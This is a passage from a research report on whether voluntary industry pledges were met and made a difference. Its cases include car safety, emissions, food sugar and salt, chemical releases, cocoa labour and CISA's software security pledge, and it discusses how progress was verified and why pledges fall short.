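| CO2 from new cars, EU | 2008 | 140 g/km | 153.5 g/km | No | Unclear | Per kilometre, yes |
| eCall, EU | 2009 | Full roll-out | No roll-out | No | No | No |
| 33/50 Program, US | 1995 | Releases 50% below 1988 | 55% below | Yes | Slightly at most | Not measured |
| PFOA, eight firms | End of 2015 | Work toward elimination | All eight reported success | Yes | Probably | Partly |
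| Chemical test data, US | End of 2004 | Full data on sponsored chemicals | About half by mid-2007 | No | Yes | Not measured |
| Sugar in food, UK | 2020 | 20% less per 100 g | 3.5% less | No | Unclear | No |
| Sugar in milk drinks, UK | 2021 | 20% less | 29.7% less by 2020 | Yes | Probably | Not measured |
| Salt in food, UK | 2017 | An average for each category | 52% of averages met | Half | Unclear | Slightly |
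| Sodium in food, US | April 2024 | Intake down from 3,400 to 3,000 mg a day | No official result | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear |
| Calories sold, US | 2015 | 1.5 trillion fewer than in 2007 | 6.4 trillion fewer by 2012 | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |
| Fatal airline accidents, US | 2007 | Rate 80% lower | About 56% lower | No | Probably | Yes |
| Cocoa certification | July 2005 | Industry-wide standards | Not delivered | No | Unclear | No |
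| Child labour in cocoa | 2020 | 70% less | More common than in 2008–09 | No | Unclear | No |

Firms reached seven of the seventeen targets and missed seven. Meeting the deadline is a poor guide to whether a pledge changed anything. Five of the pledges probably made a difference, but two of those five, on airline accidents and chemical test data, missed their targets.

Even the first test, whether a target was met, can be disputed. Brouhle and colleagues write that the 33/50 Program reached neither of its goals, citing Khanna and Damon's study. But that study covered only chemical firms up to 1993, while the goals applied to all industries and ran to 1995.

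### The largest survey

The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity, scored 161 voluntary schemes in *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015). It found the schemes through web searches. More than half were in the EU, and 68% dealt with environmental problems. The others covered areas such as advertising, labelling, and health and safety.

Each scheme could score low, medium or high on achievement, ambition and uptake. A scheme scored low on achievement if it met no more than half of its targets, and high if it met more than three quarters. A result within 10% of a target counted as meeting it. Ambition was low if the target matched business as usual or fell well short of what the policy goal needed. Uptake was low if no more than half of the relevant firms had joined.

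| | Schemes with enough information | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 91% | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| Ambition | 30% | 78% | 6% | 16% |
| Uptake | 52% | 57% | 20% | 23% |

The charity could score only 16% of the schemes, about 26, on all three. Just one of those avoided a low score.

Under this method, a scheme that misses its only target scores low whether it gets most of the way or goes backwards, so the airlines' 56% cut in fatal accidents would earn the same score as the cocoa industry's failure. RSPB also had a stake in the result, since it opposed the British government's policy of using regulation only as a last resort. But the method can make schemes look better than they were, because RSPB accepted industry's own reports where it had nothing better and credited a scheme with any improvement, whatever the cause.

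Schemes that ran alongside regulations or financial incentives, or under a threat of regulation, did better. Of these, 34% had no low scores on the measures RSPB could assess, compared with 8% of the rest. But the rest include schemes for which RSPB had no information about whether any of these applied, and RSPB treats the comparison as indicative only.

### Climate targets that expired in 2020

A newer study by Lu and two co-authors covers 1,041 companies and uses a simpler measure. Columbia News Service reports that it used figures the companies gave to CDP, a non-profit platform for environmental disclosure. Of these companies, 88 missed their targets and 320 had targets that "disappeared", which leaves 633 that met them.

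Of the companies that reported an outcome, 88% met their targets, but only 61% of all the companies are known to have done so. If every company that didn't report had also met its target, the rate would be 92%. It is probably closer to 61%, because companies that meet their targets have good reason to say so.

A company loses little by going silent about a target. NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account*, an opinion article that cites the same study, argues that companies get recognition for setting ambitious-sounding targets but face little scrutiny over whether they meet them.

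### Meeting a target without changing much

The best-known comparison of how much difference such programmes make is *Reality Check* (2007), a book edited by Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer. *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, published in Resources, summarises the book's case studies of seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, which tried to estimate what would have happened without each programme. Effects ranged from zero to 28%, but among the six energy and climate programmes the largest effect was 10% and the typical effect was nearer 5%.

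The 28% must be for the 33/50 Program, the only one of the seven that was not about energy. Depending on how the EPA's totals are read, members released between 0% and 29% less in 1995 than they would have without the programme, so 28% is close to the most generous reading.

Several of the energy programmes did well against their own targets. German industry had met most of its 2005 commitments by 2000. Cement was the only German industry with enough historical data to compare progress before and after the pledge, and its fuel efficiency improved about as fast under the pledge as in the previous two decades.

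In 2001, British industry made climate agreements with the government covering about 12,000 sites. In the first two years, emissions were well below the targets. Firms that fell short could buy emissions credits, but few did and the credits were cheap, which suggests that most firms found their targets easy. Morgenstern and Pizer conclude that the agreements had only a modest effect beyond business as usual.

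Suppose an industry's emissions per tonne of product fall by 2% a year without any pledge. After ten years they will be 18% lower. If the industry promises a 15% cut over that period, it will keep its promise even if the pledge has no effect. If it promises 30% and manages 23%, it will break its promise, but its emissions will be about 6% lower than they would otherwise have been. That is slightly more than the typical effect reported in *Reality Check*.

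Governments find it hard to tell easy targets from demanding ones, because companies know much more than officials about where their emissions are heading and what new technology could achieve. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warns in its guidance that companies can use this knowledge to keep targets at levels they would have reached anyway.

If easy targets alone explained why some schemes succeed, schemes with less ambitious targets should meet them more often. RSPB found no significant relationship between its scores for ambition and for meeting targets. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because RSPB could judge ambition for fewer than 50 schemes.

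Other reviews agree that the gains are small, though they used quite different methods:

- The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003), based on new case studies and a search of the literature, judged environmental effectiveness "often questionable" and economic efficiency generally low.
- Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies published between 1999 and 2007. RSPB reports that they found no significant improvement among participants compared with non-participants. In Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), Darnall suggests that non-participants may have set themselves tougher goals.
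- Dijkgraaf, de Jong and colleagues (2010) used data from 24 OECD countries between 1978 and 2006, and included taxes, subsidies and standards in the analysis. They found very little statistical evidence that negotiated agreements improved energy efficiency, cut CO2 or increased renewable energy. An effect of a few percent in one industry would be hard to see in such broad data.
- The UN's climate science panel, IPCC (2007), also found little evidence of significant cuts beyond business as usual, though it said that a few agreements had sped up the use of the best technology.

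The metal finishers' programme also had disappointing results, even though it set numerical goals and the industry faced the threat of a strict rule. Brouhle and colleagues found no robust evidence that members cut their air emissions more than other plants, with or without weighting by toxicity.

Dutch agreements seem to have done better. *Effectiveness of sectoral Voluntary Agreements* reports that firms in the paper, textile-finishing and fertiliser industries had reached most of their targets after four years, though it also mentions several doubtful examples. The IPCC cites an estimate that agreements and the measures supporting them accounted for 25% to 50% of the energy savings in Dutch manufacturing, which implies that at least half of the savings would have happened anyway.

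### Plastic packaging, a pledge that may help although firms are missing it

The Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a charity that promotes reuse and recycling, launched a Global Commitment on plastics in 2018 with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Its members make or use about 20% of the world's plastic packaging. Among other goals, they aimed to make all of that packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable by 2025.

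The share had reached 65.4% when the 2022 progress report came out, according to Sustainable Investor's *Progress on Plastics Misses 2025 Goals*. UNEP's *The Global Commitment 2022* (2022) said that members would probably miss key targets. Recycled content rose from 4.8% of their packaging in 2018 to 10.0% in 2021, Bizcommunity reported. After five years, members were still on course to miss many targets, but the Foundation found that they had significantly outperformed companies outside the commitment, according to Trellis' *Most companies are fumbling their 2025 plastic waste targets*.

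That comparison comes from the organisation that runs the commitment, and companies that already cared about packaging were more likely to join. It is still a useful contrast to the German case, where firms met their targets early and, in cement at least, made no visible extra progress.

The 2025 progress report covers what companies did in 2024, according to Recycling Today, so it doesn't show whether they met the targets by the deadline. Ingredients Network reports that the next phase, which runs to 2030, will have more flexible targets and that some companies have begun to adjust their own.

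### How selection distorts the counts

Many programmes have no target that anyone could count as met or missed. The IPCC describes a review by Darnall and Carmin of 61 general environmental programmes, mostly American. Two thirds did not require participants to set environmental targets and show that they had met them, and almost half had no monitoring requirements.

Other agreements have targets but too few figures to tell whether they were met, as with every industry in the German pledge except cement. The European Environment Agency thought the environment had improved under some of the six agreements it studied, but it lacked the monitoring data to say whether the agreements were the cause.

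Companies also publicise their successes. The IPCC's examples of company targets include BP, which reached its 2010 emissions goal in 2001, and DuPont, which cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 72% after promising 65%. The IPCC cites the companies' own publications for both. These examples don't show how many other companies set similar goals and stopped mentioning them.

RSPB found signs of the same problem. Schemes that it could score on at least two dimensions averaged 0.32 out of 1, against 0.18 for schemes with information on only one, so successful schemes may attract more detailed published assessments. But the better-documented schemes were no less likely to have a low score on at least one dimension, so RSPB doubts that the missing information changes its main conclusions.

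Critics also write about failures, which lowers the share of targets counted as met, but probably not enough to make up for the schemes that left no data.

### Do these surveys say anything about product safety?

Most of this evidence concerns pollution and energy, so it may not apply well to pledges to make products safer. Morgenstern and Pizer point out that energy prices already give firms a reason to cut energy use, so a pledge adds less. A carmaker doesn't lower its own bills by fitting automatic brakes, so a safety pledge may change what firms do more than an energy pledge would. The larger estimate for the 33/50 Program, which also dealt with a direct danger to health, is consistent with this.

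RSPB's figures seem to show the opposite. Of the non-environmental schemes it could assess, 88% scored low on achievement, compared with 53% of the environmental ones. But advertising and labelling codes are prominent among the non-environmental schemes, and whether a company follows an advertising code has little to do with whether it can fit a part to a car.

Success rates for one kind of pledge are therefore a poor guide to the other. Pledges to fit a part probably succeed more often than RSPB's figures suggest, as the American car pledges did, because each company can do the work itself. Easy targets are a problem for both kinds, as the light-truck and calorie pledges suggest. A product-safety pledge that every signer keeps may therefore have required little more than the companies already planned to do.

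## How was progress checked, and which checks could be trusted?

Whether a pledge counts as kept depends partly on who produced the figures. The table ranks the checks on the seventeen pledges by how much control companies had over each check, from least to most.

| Kind of check | What a company could still do | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory public records | Make mistakes in figures it files itself | 33/50 Program (the Toxics Release Inventory); fatal airline accidents; CO2 from new European cars |
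| Data that outsiders collect, such as purchased sales data, surveys or tests | Sometimes stop its own results from being published | Sugar, milk drinks and salt in Britain; sodium and calories in the US; child labour in cocoa |
| Company reports that an outside body publishes under each firm's name | Interpret the terms its own way, keep figures confidential, stop reporting early | Automatic braking, at both deadlines; PFOA; chemical test data |
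| Reports that a trade association pools | Avoid giving its own percentage | Crash compatibility; rear-seat reminders |
| No common report | Say nothing | eCall; cocoa certification |

Compulsory records, such as the Toxics Release Inventory, rank above outside data because they also cover firms that never signed, which gives evaluators a comparison group, and because they continue after a pledge ends. Outside data might be more accurate, since plants fill in their own forms for the Inventory, while food companies play no part in what a market research firm records about household shopping.

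Companies seem to meet more of their targets when they supply the figures. They met four of the six targets for which they or their trade association reported the results, and three of the nine that relied on compulsory records or outside data. Companies may report flattering figures, but the pledges also differ in difficulty. Most of the self-reported ones concerned a part or a substance that each firm controlled, while outsiders measured things like what people buy. Comparing companies' claims with independent figures for the same companies is more informative, and researchers have done this for chemical makers and power companies.

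### A code whose members graded themselves

The American chemical industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a code named Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s. The Bhopal disaster had damaged the whole industry's reputation, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices.

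Responsible Care set no pollution target and no deadline. Its pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste, and King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy this by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the industry association. The association had never expelled a member for poor performance, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

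King and Lenox tested the code using Toxics Release Inventory data for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants that belonged to about 1,500 chemical firms. Of these firms, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

The firms that joined were dirtier than others in their sector. Dirtier firms generally improved faster, so members should have too, but in the simpler models they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The safe conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members.

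The rest of the industry improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same pace as before. Members may only have looked dirtier, though, because they reported their emissions more carefully.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. This would have looked like a success for the code if there had been no separate figures for non-members.

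King and Lenox partly attribute the result to a "smoke screen". If every firm follows the same code, a poor performer looks much like a good one, and outsiders have one less clue about which firms to pressure. This works only while outsiders can't see how each firm performs. The emissions data were public, but the register did not record plant size. To find it, King and Lenox had to write a program to match the register with a commercial business database, which a plant's neighbours were unlikely to do.

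King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear plant operators inspect one another. INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which could then do its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", but are cautious about generalising because nuclear power has few companies and regulation limits the competition between them.

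### What outside auditors changed

The chemical association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, later brought in outside checks. According to Quality Digest, performance had levelled off in some areas, few people outside the industry recognised the programme, and there were calls for independent oversight. Members argued intensely over certification.

The new rule took effect in 2005. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), accredited auditing firms visited each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Members had to complete the first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

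Citing a federal government report, Andrew King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. Later studies of the program's results are less encouraging. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, comparing members with other chemical plants before and after the certification rule. It found that, on average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect on how likely or how severe they were.

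The most likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and reviewing progress. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a plant with high emissions could pass if its procedures were in order. The code also had less to add by then, because the law covered 75% of its original requirements in 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

Audits of management systems may work better outside Responsible Care. Vidovic and colleagues' 2013 draft cites two studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, the international standard that the Responsible Care audits drew on, cut pollution more than uncertified plants did. So Responsible Care is stronger evidence against relying on an auditor's independence alone than against audits in general.

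### Greenhouse gas cuts that companies reported by choice

In 1992 Congress told the Department of Energy to set up a registry where companies could voluntarily report their greenhouse gas reductions. Companies claimed reductions of 212 million tonnes for 1998, about 3.2% of American emissions and almost three times the total claimed for 1994, according to Engineered Systems, a trade magazine. Most of the largest power companies took part.

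Power companies also have to file detailed fuel-use data with a federal regulator, whether or not they use the registry. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) used such data to compare the reductions companies claimed with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and emissions from companies that did not participate fell.

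According to *Power companies turn on the greenwash*, a 2007 University of Michigan press release about an earlier version of the study, 323 of 550 reports came from companies whose emissions had increased. The registry's rules let a company report a single project instead of its whole business and choose its own baseline, and Lyon did not accuse the companies of lying.

Participants tended to be large companies with growing demand, so some would have emitted more however hard they tried. But Kim and Lyon also found that taking part had no significant effect on carbon intensity, which accounts for growth. The Department of Energy tightened the rules in 2006 and required company-wide reports. Lyon and Kim thought this would help, but they believed only mandatory reporting under uniform standards would solve the problem.

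### A software pledge that companies answered in blog posts

In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its Secure by Design pledge for makers of business software. According to CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, signers promised a good-faith effort to make measurable progress on seven goals within a year of signing, and to document that progress publicly. The goals included wider use of multi-factor authentication (a login that asks for more than a password), fewer default passwords, and fuller public reports of security flaws.

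The CISA pledge had a deadline but no common measure of progress. Under the launch announcement, companies could decide how to meet each goal and how to show that they had, so one firm could publish the share of its customers who use multi-factor authentication while another described a new feature.

The first 68 companies signed the pledge on 8 May 2024. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 that November, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) puts the number at 367. Far fewer reported on their progress. Six months in, CISA adviser Jack Cable told The Record (*CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*) that "maybe 15 or so" reports were concrete and showed measurable progress. He was pleased with their depth and said the pledge had exceeded expectations.

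In June 2025, a month after the first signers' deadline, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies, mostly with links to their own blog posts. That is at most about one in seven of the original 68 signers. Google had also published results but was not listed, so the share that had reported was higher. CISA states on the same page that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge".

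Some companies made substantial changes. Fortinet began requiring customers to receive automatic security updates, and Snowflake announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025. According to Bright Defense, Sophos reported in July 2025 that it had not fully met every goal. Such admissions are useful, but only companies that take the pledge seriously are likely to make them.

Cable said CISA would not remove companies that failed to report, because the public should be able to see who had followed through. But the progress page lists only those that did report. To find the companies that didn't, a customer has to compare the page with the list of signers and then search for reports that CISA missed.

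CISA planned for a civil-society organisation to review progress independently, because it did not want to be both the organiser and the judge. No such review seems to have appeared. The closest thing to one is a blog post from Bugcrowd, a security company that signed the pledge. In it, Casey Ellis welcomed the pledge but concluded that its impact after six months was limited because some signers lacked transparency and accountability.

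Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led the work at CISA, have since left. In November 2026 they started a nonprofit to take that work further (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) write that the industry's incentives still reward speed to market over customers' safety. They don't evaluate the pledge there, but their account suggests that it didn't solve this problem.

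### How an accurate figure can mislead

An auditor could confirm every number in a report and still leave readers with the wrong impression.

A narrow definition of what counts can let a company report a cut while its total emissions rise. Suppose a power company upgrades one plant and saves 200,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, then burns more coal at its other plants and adds 500,000. Under the registry's original rules, it could report the upgrade as a project and claim a cut of 200,000 tonnes, although its emissions had risen by 300,000.

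The choice of baseline can determine whether a company's emissions appear to have risen or fallen. The registry let companies use any year from 1987 to 1990, or the average of those years. For example, a company that emitted 9.0, 9.6, 9.2 and 9.4 million tonnes in those four years and emits 9.5 million now would show a cut of 100,000 tonnes against 1988, but a rise of 200,000 against the four-year average of 9.3 million. Companies could also use a hypothetical baseline, comparing their emissions with a forecast they had made themselves.

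Power companies in another voluntary programme, Climate Challenge, counted old work as progress. The campaign group NRDC told the Senate that they reported savings from energy-efficiency schemes that they had begun well before the programme and that customers had paid for. The industry's CO2 emissions rose by 20% between 1990 and 1999. NRDC was arguing for binding limits, and the rise also reflects growing demand for electricity, but savings from schemes that predated the programme still shouldn't be credited to it.

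An industry average can hide companies that are far behind. In 2021, the twenty carmakers in the braking pledge had fitted the system to an unweighted average of 87% of their vehicles, but Stellantis was at 43% and four others were between 58% and 72%. If a trade association had published only the average, the industry would have seemed nearly finished, and nobody would have known to ask Stellantis why 57% of its vehicles lacked the system.

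Company-by-company figures can hide differences between a company's vehicles. General Motors met the braking pledge's later target, which counted all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds together, even though only 6% of its vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds had automatic braking. Buyers of big pickups needed a separate figure for those trucks.

### What checking costs, and who paid

Published costs are hard to find, so it is easier to say who paid for the checks than how much. The cheapest checks reused records that the law already required. A professor and a doctoral student could test eight years of power companies' claims because a regulator had collected the fuel data for its own purposes. The companies that file such records every year and the agency that maintains them pay for them, and the cost is spread across every use of the data.

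Where no records existed, someone other than the companies that had made the pledge usually paid for new ones. The US Department of Labor commissioned the survey of child labour in cocoa, the British government used commercial data on food sales, and a health charity funded the evaluation of the calorie pledge. These funders had no reason to want a good result for the companies, but they could stop paying. The sodium targets illustrate this risk, since the FDA has yet to publish its evaluation.

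When companies pay their own checkers, the checkers have a reason to be lenient. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, vendors pay the laboratories that evaluate their products. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of more than 25 years of the scheme's certificates, notes that this gives the laboratories an incentive to pass products that should fail. Much of the evidence is in proprietary documents, so outsiders can't easily tell when this happens. According to the study, this conflict of interest was one reason the US standards agency, NIST, moved away from the "independent test lab" model.

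IIHS, which published the braking results, has a different incentive, because the insurers that fund it pay for crashes. But it also helped broker the pledge, so it had a reason to want the pledge to succeed. That is also why it matters that IIHS published each company's percentage. Readers could see that Honda had slipped to 93% in 2022, even though IIHS still counted it as having kept its promise.

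## Why do some pledges fall short?

Good figures are enough to establish whether a pledge fell short, but not why. The two best-supported explanations are that firms had little to fear if they missed the target and that they had promised a result that depended on other people. Vague wording and a lack of interim dates are also common explanations, but hardly anyone has tested them.

### What a threatened law is worth

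*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) sets out the main economic model of voluntary pledges. In this model, a firm will accept a voluntary burden up to the cost of the law it hopes to avoid, multiplied by the chance that the law passes.

Suppose a rule would cost a firm $100 million and has a 60% chance of passing. The expected cost is $60 million, so the firm gains from any pledge that prevents the rule for less than that. If an election then cuts the chance to 10%, the expected cost falls to $10 million. A firm that signed a $50 million pledge before the election would now do better to drop it, unless it had already spent more than $40 million.

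A pledge can still achieve more than these figures suggest, because the first cuts in pollution are usually the cheapest. If the cost rises with the square of the cut, $60 million pays for about 77% of the reduction the law would require, and $10 million pays for about 32%. A guaranteed 77% of the reduction is more, on average, than a 60% chance of all of it. A companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), showed that a single firm and its regulator can always find an agreement that benefits both, but that the size of the cut depends on how likely the law is.

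Most voluntary agreements are not binding. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, studied the case in which the only punishment for breaking a pledge is that the government starts to make a law. The firm then keeps its pledge only if doing so costs less than the future law, including lobbying, discounted for the delay. Suppose the law would cost the firm $100 million, including lobbying, and would arrive five years after the broken pledge. If the firm discounts future costs by 10% a year, it will keep a pledge that costs up to $62 million. If the law would take ten years, the limit is $39 million.

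A slow legislature makes pledges weaker, and a firm may sign one just to postpone a law. Successful lobbying also weakens pledges, because a firm that expects a mild law has less reason to keep its promise.

### Letting another firm pay

The threat usually applies to a whole industry, which creates the free-riding problem. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100, and cutting emissions by *x* units costs a firm *x*² dollars. The government wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if they don't. The table shows what one firm earns.

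| | The other firm joins the pledge | The other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| This firm joins | $96 | $84 |
| This firm stays out | $100 | $64 |

If one firm joins, the other earns more by staying out. If one stays out, the other does better to join and make the whole cut alone for $16 than to pay $36 in tax. So one firm joins, the other does nothing, and the industry meets the target. Free riding makes the cut more expensive than necessary but doesn't prevent it.

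A pledge can collapse if the target is stricter. If the government wants emissions of 12 units, a single participant would have to cut its emissions from 10 units to 2. It would earn $36, the same as under the higher tax needed to reach that target, so it has nothing to gain by joining.

Dawson and Segerson assume that the tax is certain to follow a failure. If it isn't, firms may miss even the easier target. When the probability of the tax is below about 44%, a firm whose competitor stays out would rather risk the tax than make the whole cut alone. But when the probability is above about 11%, both firms would be better off with a shared pledge than with the risk of the tax. Between about 11% and 44%, then, neither firm has a reason to start a pledge that would benefit both.

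Firms may be more likely to keep a shared pledge if they can talk to each other. Suter and Segerson's *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* reports laboratory experiments in which the results depended heavily on how severe the threatened tax was and whether participants could communicate.

### Metal finishers under a proposed rule

The EPA's Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers is a useful test because the whole industry faced a proposed rule while the programme ran. The EPA proposed wastewater limits in 1995, launched the programme at the end of 1997 and proposed stricter limits in 2001. Members promised to halve their metal releases and the hazardous sludge they put on land by 2002, and also to use less water and energy and release fewer organic chemicals. In return they got free audits, technical advice and interns to help with the paperwork.

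Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, used Toxics Release Inventory data to compare the air emissions of 65 members with those of 134 other metal finishers. They left out plants that joined in 2000 or 2001, which had little time to change.

| Average air emissions per plant (pounds) | 1995 | 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 3,464 | 3,214 | −7% |
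| Non-members | 9,805 | 4,290 | −56% |

The choice of baseline matters here too. Measured from 1996, members' emissions fell by 30% and non-members' by 46%. The non-members included some very large emitters, which had more to cut.

Brouhle and colleagues allowed for such differences. They also estimated how likely each plant was to join, since plants that joined might have been planning cuts anyway. Over the whole period, plants likely to join cut slightly more than others, but the difference could be due to chance. They cut less than others up to 1999–2000 and more after that.

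The later improvement coincided with the stricter proposal in 2001, as the threat model predicts. But the programme's own deadline was also approaching, and members had had time to use the technical advice.

Brouhle and colleagues also found that plants responded to the threatened rule whether or not they had joined. They measured this by the share of a plant's emissions that came from chemicals the rule would cover. Where that share fell, total emissions fell too. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a plant that cuts those chemicals for any reason will normally lower both its total emissions and those chemicals' share of the total. The study also had no comparison group of plants outside the threatened industry.

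Plants' decisions to join give some independent support. In the smaller of two samples, plants that emitted more of the threatened chemicals were more likely to join. Membership of the main trade association mattered more, raising the chance of joining by about 38 percentage points. Plants that had already cut their emissions were no more likely to join, so there is little sign that plants joined to claim credit for past reductions.

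In 2003 the EPA finished the rule and exempted metal finishers because it estimated that half of the independent finishing shops would otherwise close. According to an earlier paper by Brouhle and colleagues, the trade association called this "the achievement of a generation". The exemption covered plants that had ignored the programme as well as those that had joined, so the rule did not penalise free riders.

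### Ohio's letter to its largest polluters

In September 2007 Ohio's environmental agency invited 100 of the state's largest emitters of toxic chemicals to join its Tox-Minus Initiative. Ohio wanted to lose its reputation as one of the most polluted states. Plants had a month to reply, and 53 joined, including nine that had not been invited. Each chose its own five-year goal, in any form. The agency offered publicity and advice, and promised that its advisers would not tell its inspectors what they saw. All 53 plants reported on their first year, but only 42 reported on the second.

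*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) matched 48 participants with 48 non-participants that had similar emissions, inspections and industries before the programme.

| Average air emissions per plant (pounds) | 2003 | 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,006,000 | 312,000 | −69% |
| Matched non-participants | 801,000 | 352,000 | −56% |
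| All 264 non-participants | 272,000 | 100,000 | −63% |

Being invited to join seemed to matter more than joining. Among plants that never joined, those that had received an invitation letter cut their emissions by about 708,000 pounds a year more than those that hadn't. Among invited plants, joining was associated with a further cut of only about 182,000 pounds. The invitation may have mattered more because plants took it as a sign that the regulator was watching them.

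But neither effect was statistically significant when Griffiths and colleagues measured cuts in percentages. They suggest that invited plants cared about pounds because the state ranked them that way. A simpler possibility is that the letter had no effect. If every plant cut its emissions by 60%, one that started with a million pounds would cut 600,000, and one that started with 100,000 would cut 60,000. Because Ohio invited the biggest emitters, the letter could seem to have caused that difference of 540,000 pounds. Comparing plants just above and below the cut-off would have helped test this, but there were too few of them.

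Participants did cut the pollutants that the Clean Air Act regulates by more pounds than non-participants, and probably by a larger percentage too.

Other evidence for the threat model has similar limits. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) found that firms cut toxic releases faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The paper treated higher membership as a sign that regulation was more likely, but members might also complain to plants directly, which could explain the faster cuts. The clearest case may be British milk drinks, whose makers beat their sugar target after the government warned that it might extend its drinks levy to these products.

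### Causes that comparisons support

The strongest evidence that firms struggle with results outside their control comes from the American pledge on crash compatibility. Carmakers lowered their pickups' front structures on time, but the trucks' weight, which partly depended on customers, rose. Comparing the same firms over the same years rules out many other explanations. The missed targets for European cars' CO2 and for child labour on cocoa farms are weaker evidence, because the firms in those pledges also lacked individual targets.

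Customers who prefer the old product can undo what firms achieve, as growing sales of chocolate did to British manufacturers' sugar cuts. But this doesn't fully explain why the sugar programme missed its 20% target. No single food category reached a 20% cut either, and switching from yogurt to chocolate can't affect the average within a category.

There is also some evidence that pledges fall short partly because missing them has no consequences. CO2 emissions from new European cars fell more than twice as fast once binding limits were on the way, though oil prices and car taxes probably helped. In RSPB's survey, schemes backed by regulation, incentives or a threat of regulation did better than the rest.

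Companies don't always need a formal penalty to make them keep a pledge. The carmakers faced none for missing the automatic braking deadline, and all twenty met it. Under the threat model, this is expected when a promise is cheap to keep, because even a small risk of regulation or bad publicity could outweigh the cost. The promise to end child labour in cocoa was much more expensive to keep, and companies faced little risk if they broke it.

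### Causes that are plausible but untested

It is hard to find a pledge that failed mainly because some companies didn't sign, although those companies can undercut the ones that did, and AI developers face similar pressure from competitors. In the programme to publish chemical test data, companies never sponsored 265 of the chemicals left for them to take on. They had sponsored another 940 without submitting final data by July 2007, so broken promises account for nearly four fifths of the gap. Companies that didn't sign matter more for the harm that remains after others keep a pledge. Eight companies gave up PFOA, but that did not stop others from making it.

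Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether anyone is late. The signers of Europe's eCall memorandum agreed only to "work together" towards the system, so no carmaker or government had broken its word when the 2009 date passed. Vague wording may also reflect weak intentions, because companies that don't intend to do much will prefer it. Nobody has compared vague pledges with precise ones that are otherwise similar. The metal finishers' goals were precise, but over the whole period members did no better than non-members.

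The case for interim dates is weaker still. Carmakers met their automatic braking pledge without any, while Britain's food companies missed their first-year sugar goal and then the final one. Aviation beat its yearly targets until 2005 but missed the one for 2007. Interim dates should help by exposing slow firms early, and General Motors and Stellantis might have fitted automatic brakes sooner if their pledge had set some. But an interim date probably helps only if it is demanding enough to give a warning and someone responds when firms miss it.

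### Can a missed target still help?

Some scholars think it is unfair to judge voluntary programmes against a strict law, because such a law may not be an option. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) describes these programmes as weak tools that governments may use when political opposition rules out a tax. *Voluntary Regulation* (Inaraja Vera, 2025) argues that they are typically most useful where no other form of regulation is feasible. It also warns that a threat of future rules can reduce enrolment. For example, firms might stay out if they expect a law to require percentage cuts from their level when it takes effect, since those that cut early would have to cut again.

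The record partly supports this view. The aviation and chemical testing pledges both missed their targets, but flying became much safer and the EPA got far more data than it had ever obtained by requiring it, so neither pledge failed in the same sense as the cocoa industry's promises.

There is less evidence that a missed target prepares the way for a law. Of the seven missed targets in the earlier comparison, three led on to a relevant law:

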